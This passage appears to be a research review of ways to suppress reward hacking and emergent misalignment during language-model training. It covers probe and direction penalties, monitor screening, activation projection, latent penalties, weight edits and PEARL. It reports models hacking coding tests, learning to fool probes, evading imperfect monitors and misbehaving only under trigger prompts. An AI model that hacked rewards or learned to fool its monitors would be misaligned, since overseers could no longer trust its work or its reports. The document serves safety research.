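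The split is attractive because nothing rewards the model for evading it. In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should pay more attention to which motivations a model explores during reinforcement learning. In a note, they warn that clipping activations to a permitted region is likely to work only as a gentle nudge between roughly equal options. If the reward strongly favours behaviour outside the region, training will eventually find a version of that behaviour that the clipping doesn't block. The split avoids that pressure as long as the adapter is large enough to hold what the main weights are kept from learning.

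The proposal included no experiment, and Nadaf's results suggest that its weak point would be the choice of subspace. Discarding the adapter would leave the main weights with much the same filtered updates as in his test, where removing the persona subspace left misalignment at 26.6%. The outcome could be better than in his supervised runs, because the adapter's presence during training might reduce what the main weights learn, as GRAFT's forget adapter seems to do. But if a persona subspace found in activations holds only about 0.3% of the weight change, the adapter would receive very little of it, and the adapter's growth could look harmless while the main weights learned the hack.

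## Using a direction as a signal in the reward

Instead of changing the network's activations or filtering its weight updates, developers can use a direction to change the reward. After the model writes a rollout, a probe or a projection onto the direction gives that rollout a score s, and training replaces its reward r with

r' = r − λs,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model computes its answers as usual. Only the advantages change, and they determine which rollouts training reinforces.

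In the earlier example of one honest solution, one hack and fourteen failures, the honest solution and the hack each had an advantage of about 2.6. Subtracting 3 points from the hack's reward lowers it to 0.5, the same as a failure's. The honest solution's advantage then rises to about 3.9, while the hack's falls to about −0.3.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate two effects that such a penalty can have. In its simplest form, the gradient of the average score is

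E[s × ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s],

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes rollout y, and E is the average over rollouts. Training against the first term makes high-scoring rollouts less likely. Training against the second changes the weights so that the same rollout gets a lower score, which can happen without any change in behaviour. Treating s as a fixed number removes the second term. Fel and colleagues suppressed reward hacking with probe penalties in reinforcement learning, and found that the original probe stayed much more reliable when no gradient passed through its score.

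### Subtracting a sycophancy score

The idea was first tried on reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer and then supply the reward for training a chat model. These models can favour sycophantic answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used prompts that contained a misconception, and for each prompt sampled 64 answers that agreed with the misconception and 64 that corrected it. On a substantial share of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

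Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe to detect sycophancy from a reward model's activations, then subtracted the probe's score from the reward. About 400 labelled examples were enough to reach 94% test accuracy. Training only on opinion questions would have taught the probe to treat any agreement as sycophantic, so they added questions with known answers and labelled agreement with a correct user as acceptable. This distinction matters because suppressing sycophancy can also reduce agreement with true statements, as Buchan's steering direction did.

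Papadatos and Freedman had the chat model OpenChat-3.5 write up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest reward. In the prompts, the user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. The researchers measured how much more often the comments became positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. With the reward model UltraRM, choosing from more comments widened this gap under the original reward and narrowed it under the penalised one. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, sycophancy fell even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

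*One Bias After Another* (2026) deletes bias directions from a reward model's final activations instead of subtracting a score. The two operations are closely related. A reward model usually ends in a linear layer, so its reward is w·h + b. Removing a unit vector p from h gives

w·h + b − (w·p)(p·h).

Deleting the direction p is the same as subtracting λ(p·h) from the reward with λ = w·p. It therefore removes exactly the bonus or penalty that the reward model attached to the direction, while a larger λ can turn a bonus into a penalty.

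In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared these two options during reinforcement learning. They trained a network to reconstruct the reward behind a finished model's behaviour, used an SAE to split that reward into features, and identified the features that contributed unusually strongly to known hacks. In a test with a known true reward, ordinary training left a gap of 1.86 between the proxy and the true reward. Further training without the hacking features reduced the gap to 0.62, and penalising them reduced it to 0.41. With KL regularisation, the gap was 1.42. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacks, so it can't target a hack that nobody has seen.

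*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to reward good behaviour. When one probe detects a likely false claim, the model tries to retract or correct it, and other probes score the attempt.

### Choosing answers with a probe and training on its score

Papadatos and Freedman's test put little optimization pressure on the probe. Picking the best of 32 answers leaves the weights unchanged, so the model cannot learn to produce answers that the probe wrongly scores as honest. Reinforcement learning can teach it to do that over many updates. Two student projects at Stanford illustrate the difference, although both are small and provide only weak evidence.

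Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-0.5B had solved an arithmetic puzzle. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the probe scored the correct one higher about 98% of the time. Using it to choose among sixteen answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when the model was trained with the probe's score as its only reward, that score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 within 100 steps, while the average score from an exact checker fell from 0.57 to 0.32. In a second run, every answer eventually contained at least three stylistic markers of careful reasoning, such as "step by step", whether or not the arithmetic was right.

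Multiplying the probe's score by the checker's score prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1. It also worked to keep the checker's reward and use the probe only to select which rollouts to train on. Both fixes need a checker that the model cannot fool, and a coding environment with a loophole does not have one.

The other project trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward subtracted both a judge model's score for deference and the activation along a sycophancy direction. The activation fell by more than one standard deviation, but the judge's score did not change significantly. The two penalties had different scales, and the activation had no fixed limit, so lowering it was probably the easiest way to gain reward. This was a single run with one weighting, and a smaller weight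 on the direction might have worked better.

### Penalising the shortcut direction

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, the current version of their paper, provide the most direct comparison of these methods against reward hacking. They took the shortcut direction from general sentences, so their penalty needs no examples of the hack. For each rollout they project activations from layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model onto the direction, which gives a score s. They then compare it with the rest of the group:

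z = (s − group mean) / max(group standard deviation, 0.1).

Only rollouts with above-average scores receive a penalty. The method, called advantage modification, has two versions:

- additive: r' = r − α × max(z, 0)
- multiplicative: r' = r × (1 − α × σ(z)) if z > 0, and r' = r otherwise.

Here α sets the strength, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. GRPO computes the advantages from the modified rewards.

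Wu and Tang compared both versions with two other methods. The first penalised rollouts that a language-model judge identified as hacks. The second projected out the shortcut direction while the model generated its rollouts, but only where the activation along that direction was positive. All runs lasted 200 steps. Each cell below gives the hacking rate on test problems with the loophole open, then the share of problems solved with it closed.

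| Training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% / 1.2% | 78.9% / 1.9% | 79.0% / 11.5% | 75.2% / 14.0% |
| Projection during rollouts | 72.3% / 6.1% | 53.4% / 3.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Language-model judge | 31.6% / 8.1% | 23.6% / 4.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% / 4.2% | 47.8% / 3.0% | 47.9% / 13.2% | 44.0% / 16.2% |
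| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% / 12.0% | 15.1% / 5.1% | 18.1% / 20.1% | 16.0% / 24.5% |

The multiplicative penalty produced the lowest hacking rate and the highest solve rate in all four models, but models trained with it still hacked in about one in seven to one in four answers.

The form of the penalty mattered more than the source of the signal. On Phi-4-mini, the two versions of the penalty used the same direction but differed by 40 percentage points, while the multiplicative version beat the judge by only 7 points. The judge needs only text, not activations, so a developer could reasonably try it first.

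The projection result is rather disappointing, and it is the closest test so far of activation projection against reward hacking during reinforcement learning. However, Wu and Tang describe a weaker operation than Nadaf's, because they project only while the model writes, whereas Nadaf also projected in the pass that computes the gradient. Any hack the model still writes earns the full 3.5 points, and the update can then strengthen the hack through all the activations, including those along the shortcut direction. Projecting in both passes might therefore work better, but Wu and Tang did not try it.

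### Why the strength of the penalty matters

On Phi-4-mini, the hacking rate under the multiplicative penalty was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, and higher values of α made little further difference. This may be because, at α = 2, the factor 1 − 2σ(z) is negative whenever z is positive, so the penalty turns the reward negative for every rollout with an above-average score. At α = 1, the factor stays positive, so a hack keeps part of its reward.

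Whether that part is enough to reinforce hacking depends on how common hacking is. Suppose that all the hacks in a group have the same high score and all other rollouts have the same low one. If a share p of the group hacks, then each hack has z = √((1 − p)/p), which shrinks as p grows. A successful hack starts with 3.5 points, so its modified reward in a group of sixteen would be:

| Hacks in the group | z of each hack | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 | Additive, α = 2 |
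|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.07 | −3.36 | −4.25 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.53 | −2.45 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.94 | −1.62 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 1.26 | −0.98 | 2.35 |

An ordinary failure gets a reward of 0.5. With the multiplicative penalty at α = 1, a hack gets more reward than a failure once hacks make up about a quarter of the group. With the additive penalty at α = 2, the threshold is just under a third. Both penalties are strong against a rare hack but weaken as it spreads. The multiplicative penalty at α = 2 keeps the reward for hacking negative however common hacks become, which probably accounts for most of its advantage. Wu and Tang instead attribute the advantage to the multiplicative version concentrating its effect on rollouts with high rewards. It does do this, but that doesn't explain the sudden change between α = 1 and α = 2.

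The same rule penalises correct solutions even when no rollout in the group hacks. Roughly half of them will have above-average shortcut scores, and at α = 2 each of those gets a negative reward. Correct solutions still earn more than failures on average, which may be why Wu and Tang's runs without a loophole lost almost no coding ability. If every rollout in a group hacks, those with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward, so training favours hacks that the direction detects poorly.

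### Where the score comes from

The formulas also help settle where Wu and Tang read the score. All rollouts in a group share the same prompt, so if the score came from the prompt's last token, as they describe, every z would be 0 and neither version would change any reward. Even if scores were compared across several prompts, the additive version would still have no effect on training, because it would subtract the same amount from every reward in a group, and GRPO would cancel that change when it subtracts the group's mean.

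Yet the additive penalty reduced hacking by 31 to 35 percentage points in all four models. Rounding errors could produce tiny differences between scores, but these would be unrelated to hacking. The score must therefore vary with the answer, most likely because the code reads activations after the model has written at least part of it. This is worth checking first in any replication, since following the written description literally would give no penalty.

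Wu and Tang do not report the spread across random seeds for these runs. They also chose α = 2 from the results on Phi-4-mini, which may make that model's result look too good. They used the same value for the other three models without further tuning, and the methods ranked in the same order. The multiplicative version's lead over the additive one is therefore probably real, but its small lead over the judge is much less certain.

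### Penalty or screening

*Steering RL Training* shows how much results can depend on the random seed. The paper reports three training runs of Qwen3-4B per condition in the run_tests() environment and tests two ways of using a monitor. A penalty subtracts 3 points from every rollout the monitor flags, which cancels the reward for passing the tests. Screening leaves flagged rollouts out of the update.

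With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed at about zero under the penalty and reached 0.9% under screening. Some hacking remained under screening because the model increasingly wrote correct answers that also overwrote the tests. The monitor did not flag these as hacks, so training continued to reinforce overwriting. The penalty gave successful hacks a lower reward than honest solutions, which also discouraged related behaviour.

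Screening could also fail when the monitor was inaccurate. In one run, it removed more than half of the rollouts. Correct answers were rare, so the few hacks that the monitor missed dominated the remaining rollouts, and hacking took over. Across all the monitors, with equal numbers of runs for each method, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with screening and one with a penalty. At the same monitor accuracy, screening reduced coding performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than the penalty did, because a false alarm removes a good answer from the update without punishing it.

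### How an 80% monitor beat a 90% monitor

One of the monitors was a linear probe, which amounts to a direction with a threshold. Unlike Wu and Tang's direction, it was trained on actual hacks, which came from models that had already learned to exploit loopholes. No gradient passed through the probe during the model's training. The probe classified 80% of rollouts correctly, but hacking stayed at 0% when it was used as a penalty. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time and made random errors, hacking averaged 15%.

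Accuracy is misleading here because it treats missed hacks and false alarms alike. Each run with the probe penalty had at most three successful hacks in roughly 51,000 rollouts, so nearly all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms, on about one ordinary rollout in five. The probe's 80% accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of how many hacks it would catch. The simulated monitor, by contrast, was designed to miss one hack in ten.

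Those misses make hacking profitable. A hack earns 0.5 when the monitor catches it and 3.5 when it doesn't, so its expected reward is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

A failed solution earns 0.5, or less on average once false alarms are included. A penalty of 3 points cannot push the expected reward for hacking below 0.5, even if the monitor catches every hack. A penalty of 4 would reduce the expected reward for hacking to −0.1, but would also punish false alarms more heavily.

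The expected reward for honestly trying to solve the problem matters too. With the same monitor, a correct solution has an expected reward of 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 3.2, and a failure 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−2.5) = 0.2. If the model solves a share q of the problems, an honest attempt receives 0.2 + 3q on average. This exceeds the 0.8 expected from hacking only when q is above 20%, which is about the share of the training problems that Qwen3-4B solved before training. Early in training, hacking and honest attempts therefore had about the same expected reward, and chance could easily decide which one spread.

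The results fit this account. Most runs either avoided hacking almost entirely or ended with a rate of 40% to 60%. The 15% average came from three runs, only one of which hacked substantially, so that run probably reached about 45%. Three runs are also too few to establish that the probe was better, because a method that fails in one run out of three in the long term would still produce three clean runs about 30% of the time.

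The paper suggests that the probe may also have detected precursors of hacking. If so, some of its false alarms would have been useful, because they discouraged steps toward a hack before the model found one that worked. The paper does not test this. Systematic false alarms also have a drawback, because the model can learn during training which features of an answer trigger them, whereas random errors have no pattern to exploit.

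Later experiments by Wong and colleagues, with ten seeds and 400 steps instead of three seeds and 200 steps, support the concern about systematic errors. They trained their main probe on general examples of bad behaviour, not on hacks in the coding environment. Most runs that used this probe as a penalty still ended in reward hacking, and simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well or better. A probe's high accuracy before training is therefore a poor reason to trust it as a penalty.

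The probe's training examples made a large difference. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on answers from three runs in which Qwen3-4B had learned to hack. The penalty based on this probe suppressed hacking when they repeated those three runs and in seven new ones. The probe in *Steering RL Training* was also trained on hacks from the same kind of environment, which may explain its success better than its accuracy does.

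## Whether the behaviour returns by another route

Blocking a direction leaves the incentive to learn the behaviour in place. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples may still be hard to predict without the unwanted trait, as in the toy model, where some loss was left over. In reinforcement learning, a successful hack still earns reward. Training therefore keeps pushing the model towards any version of the behaviour that the block doesn't cover.

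The term "rerouting" covers four different outcomes, each of which calls for different evidence.

| Route | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Other directions in the blocked layer carry the same information | Restoring that layer's original activations stops the behaviour, and new directions found there can steer it |
| Later layers work around the block | Freezing the later layers prevents the return, or the behaviour survives when the blocked layer has its original activations |
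| Training rebuilds the deleted direction | After further training, a new search finds the direction inside the cleared subspace, and it affects behaviour again |
| The behaviour survives only under certain prompts | Answers to ordinary prompts look clean, but prompts that resemble the training data bring the behaviour out |

Training length matters for all four, because a model may take longer to learn a new way of exploiting the reward than it took to learn the original one. If the behaviour is absent after one epoch, the projection may only have delayed it.

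### Longer training under a latent penalty

*BLOCK-EM* studies rerouting in the most detail. Its penalty on 20 SAE latents nearly eliminated misalignment at the highest strength. Those runs made a single pass through 5,900 examples, or only about 92 updates of 64 examples each.

As fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued for more epochs with the penalty on, misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty strengths. After two epochs at λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned, compared with 21% after one epoch at a weaker penalty of λ = 1,000. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the longer runs kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it to zero.

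Misalignment came back even though the penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 latents were still suppressed and the fine-tuning loss had not simply outweighed the penalty. *BLOCK-EM* considers three explanations: the latents' meanings drifted, the 20 latents covered only some of the relevant directions in layer 20, or the layers after 20 learned to bypass the constraint.

If the latents had changed meaning, holding them at their old levels would no longer restrain the features they used to represent. To check for drift, *BLOCK-EM* measured how accurately the frozen SAE could reconstruct layer 20's activations during the longer training. The reconstruction stayed accurate, which makes a widespread change in the latents' meaning unlikely. But a change confined to 20 of about 131,000 latents would barely affect the average error, and later layers could start using a latent differently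 without affecting the reconstruction.

*BLOCK-EM* tested whether misalignment returns through changes in the later layers, which the penalty's gradient doesn't reach. It repeated the long runs with layers 21 to 32 frozen, so that they processed layer 20's output exactly as the original model would. Misalignment still returned. It can therefore return without changes in the later layers, although such changes may contribute when those layers aren't frozen.

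Activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while both process the same text, gave further evidence. For each new token of an answer, the patch replaced the layer-20 activation of the two-epoch model, which had given 32% misaligned answers, with the original model's. The later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals.

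The later layers therefore could not produce the misalignment from the original model's layer-20 activations, and depended on a signal that came through layer 20. Because the patch replaced the whole activation, it doesn't show which directions carried that signal.

A second patching test replaced only the activations of the prompt's tokens, at one layer at a time, then let the model answer normally. Patching a layer before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or a later one. *BLOCK-EM* treats this as weak evidence that the earlier layers set up the behaviour. Part of the pattern may come from the test's design, because a patch after layer 5 changes the prompt activations that 27 later layers receive, while a patch after layer 25 affects only seven.

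These results leave incomplete coverage as the most likely explanation, which *BLOCK-EM* also favours. On this account, layers 1 to 20 learned to pass on a similar signal through parts of layer 20 that the penalty did not cover. *BLOCK-EM* repeated its latent search on the two-epoch model to look for such a route. The 20 best latents averaged 14 points on the same induction-plus-repair score, compared with 24 for the original set.

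Layer 20 therefore still contained latents that could control the behaviour, though less strongly. The two-epoch model had less misalignment to remove, which may explain part of the gap.

The last test combined latents from both searches into a set of 100 and repeated the long training. Misalignment was consistently lower than with the original 20 latents, across epochs and penalty strengths, but *BLOCK-EM* does not report that the larger set stopped the misalignment from returning.

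This comparison also made the set of latents five times as large. In a separate comparison of 15 latent sets, size mattered much more than which search had supplied the latents. A fairer control would use 100 latents from the first search alone. Without that control, the result shows that covering more latents helps, but not that the signal was rerouted through the newly found ones. The evidence that the signal passed through layer 20 is considerably stronger than the evidence about which latents carried it.

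### Why a hard projection may last longer

Nadaf's activation projection, by contrast, still prevented nearly all misalignment after a second epoch. However, epochs differ in length between papers. Nadaf reports 375 updates per epoch for other fine-tuning runs in the same paper, about four times as many as in *BLOCK-EM*. The projection may therefore have kept working for more updates than the penalty did, though each update probably used fewer examples.

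The difference could have several causes. The projection removes its subspace completely at three layers, so a signal that bypasses the first projection still has to get past two more. The penalty restrains only selected latents at one layer. The models also differ, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the choice between projection and penalty alone.

The projected model also never learned to give bad financial advice, so training apparently found no route, narrow or broad, to the behaviour in its examples. In the one-epoch experiments, models trained with the latent penalty did learn the narrow behaviour, so they already had a way to produce bad advice that further training could extend. A fair comparison would train the same model with each method until both versions had learned the narrow task equally well, then continue for several more epochs. The two-epoch projection result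 is encouraging, but the run was too short to rule out a slower return.

### Editing the weights after training

It would be convenient to train a model normally and delete the unwanted direction afterwards. Nadaf tried three such edits with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and all three failed. Each edit used the operation

W ← (I − UUᵀ)W,

where W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, or the change that fine-tuning made to such a matrix, and the columns of U are the directions to delete. The edited matrix can no longer write along those directions.

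Nadaf tried to separate a model's general disposition to misbehave from its ability to portray a bad character. He found a direction for the disposition by presenting the same answer as the work of a misaligned assistant and of an aligned one. He then removed from this direction the part that the model also uses to quote villains, and deleted the rest from the original model's weights. The log-probability margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 nats (natural-logarithm units), while a similar margin for portraying bad characters fell by 0.46. The difference was not statistically significant, so the edit showed no sign of targeting misalignment selectively.

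Another edit subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of the three published misaligned models. Fine-tuning had raised their misalignment margins by about 30 nats, and the subtraction lowered them by at most 0.15 nats. This small effect is unsurprising because very little of the weight changes lay in the persona subspace.

Nadaf used the remaining edit to test whether a direction had been removed or only suppressed. He deleted the persona subspace from six matrices in the original model, which had not had the harmful fine-tuning, then added the main persona direction back to the activations at increasing doses (a dose of 0.15 is 15% of a typical activation's length). If the edit had removed the model's capacity for the behaviour, producing the behaviour should have taken a larger dose.

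| Model | Injected direction | Lowest tested dose that raised the margin by over 4 nats | Rise in margin per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Persona | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited | Persona | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited | Persona, extracted again after the edit | 0.15 | 76.1 |
| Edited | Random | None up to 0.30 | 1.1 |

The edited model needed the same dose and responded slightly more steeply. When Nadaf extracted the persona direction again, about 97% of its squared length lay inside the subspace he had cleared, compared with less than 0.1% for a random direction. He concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it.

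The edit changed only six of the model's 96 matrices that write to the residual stream. The other 90 could still write along the persona directions, which probably explains why those directions were easy to find again. Injection also adds the direction straight to the activations, bypassing the edited matrices, and the edit barely changed how the model reads it, so a similar response at the same dose is unsurprising.

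No training took place after the edit, so the 97% figure does not show that the model rebuilt a deleted direction. As Nadaf notes, the figure describes what can be read from the activations, not a recovery in the weights. A direct test would be to delete the direction, fine-tune the model on bad advice again, and track whether the direction regained its influence.

The three edits are also limited because they apply directions found in activations directly to the weights, although fine-tuning mostly changes the weights along other directions. Nadaf did not try deleting the write core, the shared directions he had taken from actual weight changes, from a finished model. The failures are good evidence against this simple kind of edit, but they don't rule out every edit after training. Nadaf also measured the failures by the probabilities of fixed answers and did not have the edited models write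 their own.

### Behaviour that returns with the right prompt

Nadaf also gave the edited model a trigger prompt, similar to an inoculation prompt, without injecting anything, and the misalignment margin rose. In the main text, Nadaf reports that the rise exceeded the 4-nat threshold and interprets it as the disposition returning, but according to the appendix and its results table, the margin did not reach the threshold. The comparison also doesn't include the original model with the same prompt, so the rise could be an ordinary effect of the wording. The result is weak evidence that the edit hid the disposition.

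The evidence that other interventions can hide misalignment is much stronger. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in supervised fine-tuning: mixing harmless examples into the data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. After each one, a model could look well behaved on standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled its training data.

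In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o for one epoch on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt was changed from being bored on a road trip to being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

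The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary chat data and again trained for one epoch. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they added a system prompt telling the model to put its answer inside a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 43.3% and 31.2%.

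Some models that had learned from insecure code still misbehaved in response to coding cues after further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. With inoculation prompting, the inoculation prompt itself could trigger the misbehaviour, as could prompts of similar form, even one with the opposite meaning. Drake and Eberstadt's clean result with inoculation might therefore not hold for prompts that resemble their sentence about a security exercise. Models that learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning showed less conditional misalignment, but still some.

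None of these interventions removes a direction, but the same test should apply to methods that do. Nadaf's results provide a partial check, since the model trained under projection gave no bad financial advice in 236 scored answers to questions from its training domain. The topic alone therefore did not trigger the behaviour, but other cues, such as the format of the training examples, still could.

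This check matters more for the latent penalty, because *BLOCK-EM* deliberately preserves bad answers in the training domain. A model that gives bad financial advice but behaves well elsewhere already behaves conditionally. The check should test whether a financial cue also brings out deception or other misconduct absent from the training examples.

### Suppression that survives further training

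A stricter test is to remove all restraints and train the model on the bad data again. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, did this with models that already misbehaved. Their method, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning on the model's behaviour and does not intervene on its internal directions.

PEARL first collects bad answers from the misbehaving model. During training, it cuts some of these off at random points and has the model continue from there, alongside ordinary rollouts that start from the prompt. A continuation earns a high reward if it returns to good behaviour. The update changes only how the model continues, not how likely it is to write the bad opening. The model therefore practises recovering from mistakes that it might rarely make in its own rollouts.

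He et al. tested PEARL on two kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The first was broad misalignment from training on insecure code, which affected 29.5% of answers. The second was following a planted hint to a wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. Some hints resembled a reward loophole, such as a line of grading code that named the wrong option. The hint-following rate was initially 70.3%. It counts questions where the model switched from the correct answer to the planted one when given the hint.

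| Behaviour and stage | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment after suppression | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Misalignment after 18,000 more insecure-code examples | 14.8% | 6.3% | Under 2% |
| Hint-following after suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Hint-following after 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Hint-following after 2,000 more hint-following examples | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |

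The partial bad answers seem to account for much of the improvement. In one comparison, GRPO without them reached 3.2% misalignment after 2,000 further insecure-code examples, while PEARL with two partial bad answers per prompt stayed at or below 0.3% through 18,000. PEARL also did better than a GRPO run with the same number of rollouts per prompt, so extra sampling does not explain the difference.

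The results are less encouraging for hint-following, which is closer to reward hacking. After retraining on only 2,000 examples, PEARL's hint-following rate had risen to more than a fifth. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning resisted the same retraining better than PEARL did. He and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning works well there because its examples can target the hint directly. The low misalignment figures come from the standard questions, which contain no coding cues, so given what Dubiński and colleagues found, the retrained models should also be tested on questions with such cues.

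PEARL's success against broad misalignment sets a demanding standard for methods that remove a direction, though it doesn't show that they would last as well. In the long *BLOCK-EM* runs, misalignment returned within 11,800 examples even with the penalty on, while PEARL withstood 18,000 with no protection in place. The models and datasets differ too much for a direct ranking, but a developer releasing open weights has to worry about training without protection, since anyone can continue training the model.

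### Rerouting while a hack earns reward

None of these studies looked for rerouting inside a model while training rewarded the model for a hack. In the closest results, Deng and colleagues' larger trusted subspaces prevented hacking only until about step 200, and Wu and Tang's projection during rollouts only partly suppressed it over 200 steps. Neither result shows which route the hacking took. Partial suppression could reflect rerouting, or the projection may never have fully blocked the original route.

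Reinforcement learning may also make new routes easier to learn. In supervised fine-tuning, a new route is useful only if it helps the model predict the examples, and only to that extent. With GRPO, a rare successful hack receives a large advantage, which strengthens whatever computation produced it. Models can also learn to evade a monitor when training penalises them for what it detects.

A convincing test would continue training well past the point where an unprotected model starts to hack. If hacking returned, researchers could repeat the run with the later layers frozen and patch the original model's activations into the blocked layer, as *BLOCK-EM* did. These tests would help researchers tell whether the hacking now relied on other directions in that layer or bypassed the layer.

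## What removal costs in capability

A block broad enough to stop a behaviour from returning is also more likely to damage something useful. The model may fail to learn the task in its training data, which researchers check with held-out questions from that task. It may become less coherent or less skilled in general, which they check with coherence scores and standard benchmarks. It may also lose the ability to depict bad behaviour for people with a good reason to ask, such as novelists or security teams, so researchers test it with prompts that ask for a convincing villain or an explanation of malware.

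### Learning the trained task

Before running the projection experiment, Nadaf decided that the narrow behaviour, giving reckless financial advice, should stay within 5 percentage points of its rate under ordinary fine-tuning. That rate was 90.2% of the relevant answers. When he projected out the persona subspace during training, it fell to 0%.

The measurement can't establish a total loss of the trained task, although the result looks like one. Nadaf tested financial advice by reusing answers from the misalignment test instead of asking separate questions. He kept the coherent answers about finance and counted one as showing the trained behaviour if its alignment score was below 50. He counted an answer on another topic as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30. Both results therefore depend on the same score, and the projection raised its average from 34 to about 93. A rise that large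 puts nearly every answer above both thresholds, whatever the model learned about finance.

A check with harmless data has the same flaw. Nadaf also applied the projection while fine-tuning on good medical advice, and counted an answer as showing the trained behaviour if its alignment score was at least 50. All 39 relevant answers met that threshold, as they would after any intervention that raises alignment scores. With projection, the number of relevant answers also fell from 824 to 236 in the finance runs and from 13 to 5 in the extreme sports runs, so the rates with and without projection describe different sets of answers.

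The choice of task also makes the result a poor guide to whether a model could still learn to program under projection. Reckless financial advice is arguably part of the disposition that Nadaf wanted to prevent, so a method that removes the disposition may have to remove the advice too. Learning to program doesn't depend on cheating in the same way. A better test would mix the bad advice with examples of a harmless new skill, such as the algebra with swapped symbols that Kaczér and colleagues used, and measure whether the model learns that skill.

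*BLOCK-EM* measured performance on the trained task separately. For financial advice, judge models graded how incorrect each answer was from 1 to 5, ignoring whether it was unsafe more broadly, and a 4 or 5 counted as success. Each domain had 30 to 100 held-out questions. At λ = 13,000, the success rate fell by 4.14% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over six domains and two seeds. That would reduce a rate of 80% to about 77%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few questions. The fine-tuning loss, which needs no judge, also rose only modestly in the finance runs. Training can therefore prevent most broad misalignment while the model still learns to give bad advice.

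But the average could hide larger losses, because the same absolute change is a larger relative change in a domain that starts from a low rate. If one domain doubled from 10% to 20% while the other five each lost a fifth of their success rate, the average relative change would be zero. *BLOCK-EM* also reports, surprisingly, that the penalty improved performance on the trained task with a larger set of 42 latents, which this effect may help explain. The improvement is 40.37% in the text and 24.65% in a figure caption, both for λ = 10,000, so its size is uncertain. Success rates for each domain, in percentage points, would be easier to interpret.

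At a penalty strength of λ = 13,000, the share of incoherent answers rose by an average of 2.72 percentage points across the six domains. In the finance runs, 12% of answers were incoherent at λ = 10⁵, the setting with the least misalignment. Incoherent answers here include off-topic and absurd answers as well as garbled ones. A 12% rate would be a serious defect in a deployed assistant, so the weaker penalty is more realistic.

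### General skill when there is nothing to prevent

Coherence rose under Nadaf's projection, but he did not test the projected model's general capability, and a coherent model can still be worse at mathematics or programming. Capping activations in a finished model barely changed how many problems it solved, and Meek and colleagues note that capping disturbs activations less than adding a steering vector everywhere. Preserving capability is harder when the intervention is applied during training, because any disturbance can then affect what the model learns.

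In an environment with a loophole, the intervention can affect the final solve rate in two ways. Less hacking gives the model more practice at solving problems honestly, but the intervention may also interfere with learning, as false alarms from an inaccurate monitor can. To isolate the interference, Wu and Tang repeated their training with the loophole closed, then tested the models on LeetCode and two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each cell gives the share solved by Phi-4-mini, then by Llama-3.2-3B.

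| Intervention, loophole closed | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% / 6.8% | 68.2% / 48.7% | 52.4% / 42.2% |
| Projection during rollouts | 12.6% / 6.6% | 65.2% / 51.2% | 52.4% / 40.0% |
| Language-model judge | 15.0% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 50.0% | 52.4% / 44.0% |
| Additive penalty | 12.7% / 6.4% | 65.2% / 48.8% | 52.4% / 42.2% |
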